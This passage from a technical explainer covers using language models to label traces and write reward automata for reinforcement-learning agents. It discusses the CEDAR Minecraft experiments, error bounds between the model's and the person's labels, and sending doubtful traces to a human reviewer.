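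With this method, a person would not have to answer the membership queries but would still have to answer the equivalence queries. The method worked better when one counterexample stood for a group of strings, such as "S, any digit, then #run". At depth 2, grouping raised the success rate of gpt-oss-120b from 47.6% to 85.7%. A person may find it easy to give such a general correction, for instance "any run that breaks a decoration first".

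Newer language models can also write a reward machine directly from a description. *RM-VLM* (2026), by Parac, Ardon and colleagues, uses a language model to write the machine and a second model, which can interpret images, as the labelling function. In three simulated domains, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with other image-based reward methods. But a machine written by a language model is still only a hypothesis, so the learner in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discards such automata when counterexamples contradict them.

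### A person who corrects the model's automaton

The closest test of a person and a model sharing the work is by Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026), in *CEDAR*. Their agent plays Minecraft, and GPT-5.5 answers the membership queries. The environment can provide counterexamples for skills such as making a pickaxe, because the agent either ends up with a pickaxe or doesn't. For three constraints, a human expert, one of the authors, supplied the counterexamples, whose labels override the model's:

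| Constraint | Counterexamples from the person |
|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 |
| Mine only at night | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 |

The forest constraint needs only two states, so L* would need at most one counterexample to learn it from correct labels. The person therefore probably had to compensate for wrong labels or for CAPAL's cautious merging, which CEDAR also uses.

The researchers combined the "sleep at night" automaton with one for finding diamonds. The agent found a diamond and obeyed the constraint in all five runs. Two agents that write program code instead, each tested with and without automatic checks of the constraint, did not do both in any of their 20 runs. The combined automaton was tested in only five runs, and the person who corrected the automata knew the method well.

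CEDAR also lets the model choose the alphabet from 1,429 available symbols. If the model leaves out an event that a constraint depends on, the automaton can't express that constraint, and the agent may still appear to succeed. Chen and colleagues list another failure that counterexamples can't repair, in which the person and the model misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

### Agreement with the model and with the person

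Fast labeling makes large test sets practical. If the error tolerance drops from 5% to 0.1% and δ stays at 5%, the third round of random testing needs 5,076 labels. A person taking 14 seconds per label would need almost 20 hours, whereas a checking program could label them almost instantly.

But these tests compare the hypothesis only with the model. If the hypothesis disagrees with the model on at most a fraction ε of traces, and the model disagrees with the person on at most a fraction η, then the hypothesis disagrees with the person on at most ε + η. More labels from the model reduce ε but not η. To show that η is at most 5% with 95% confidence, the person would have to agree with the model on all of 60 random traces, and the same 60 labels could test the final hypothesis directly. The model therefore helps find a good hypothesis, but it can't replace the person in the final check.

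Gaps in the person's description are a particular danger. Suppose the person writes "fetch coffee and bring it to the office" and forgets to mention the decorations. A model that takes the sentence literally will label "x c o" good. With one extra state allowed, the W-method tests 52 traces, and the model labels 17 of them wrongly. All 52 labels fit a three-state automaton in which decorations have no effect, so the learner finds no contradiction. A human teacher would have noticed the omission when reading the first trace with a broken decoration.

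### Sending only the doubtful traces to the person

A natural compromise is to keep the labels that the model gives with high confidence and have the person label the remaining traces. Suppose the description is "fetch coffee and bring it to the office without breaking a decoration", which doesn't specify what happens if the agent breaks one after the delivery. In the run that takes 94 labels to learn and test the coffee task, 16 traces involve breaking a decoration after the delivery. If the model answered "unsure" only for those, the person would label 16 traces instead of 94, or could cover all 16 with one general answer about breaking decorations after the delivery.

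The difficulty is getting the model to flag the questions it can't answer reliably. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for a date and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. An "unsure" option would have missed this error, but comparing the answers would have exposed it. A program could therefore ask each question several times in different words, or compare the model's answers with those of a checking program, and send every disagreement to the person.

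Neither signal reveals a mistake that the model makes confidently every time, so the person should also review some traces on which the model appears certain. When the description omits decorations, the model labels 32 of the 52 traces good, and 17 of those include a broken decoration. If the person reviewed four of the 32 at random, they would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad trace. The review should also include some traces that the model rejects.

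Nobody appears to have tested this division of labour. L\*LM discards traces that the model is unsure about, and its corrections come from demonstrations. In CEDAR, the person corrects finished hypotheses but doesn't see the traces that the model is unsure about. An experiment would have to measure how often the model is unsure or inconsistent on the traces where it disagrees with the person, because the person would see a disagreement only by chance if the model was sure and consistent.
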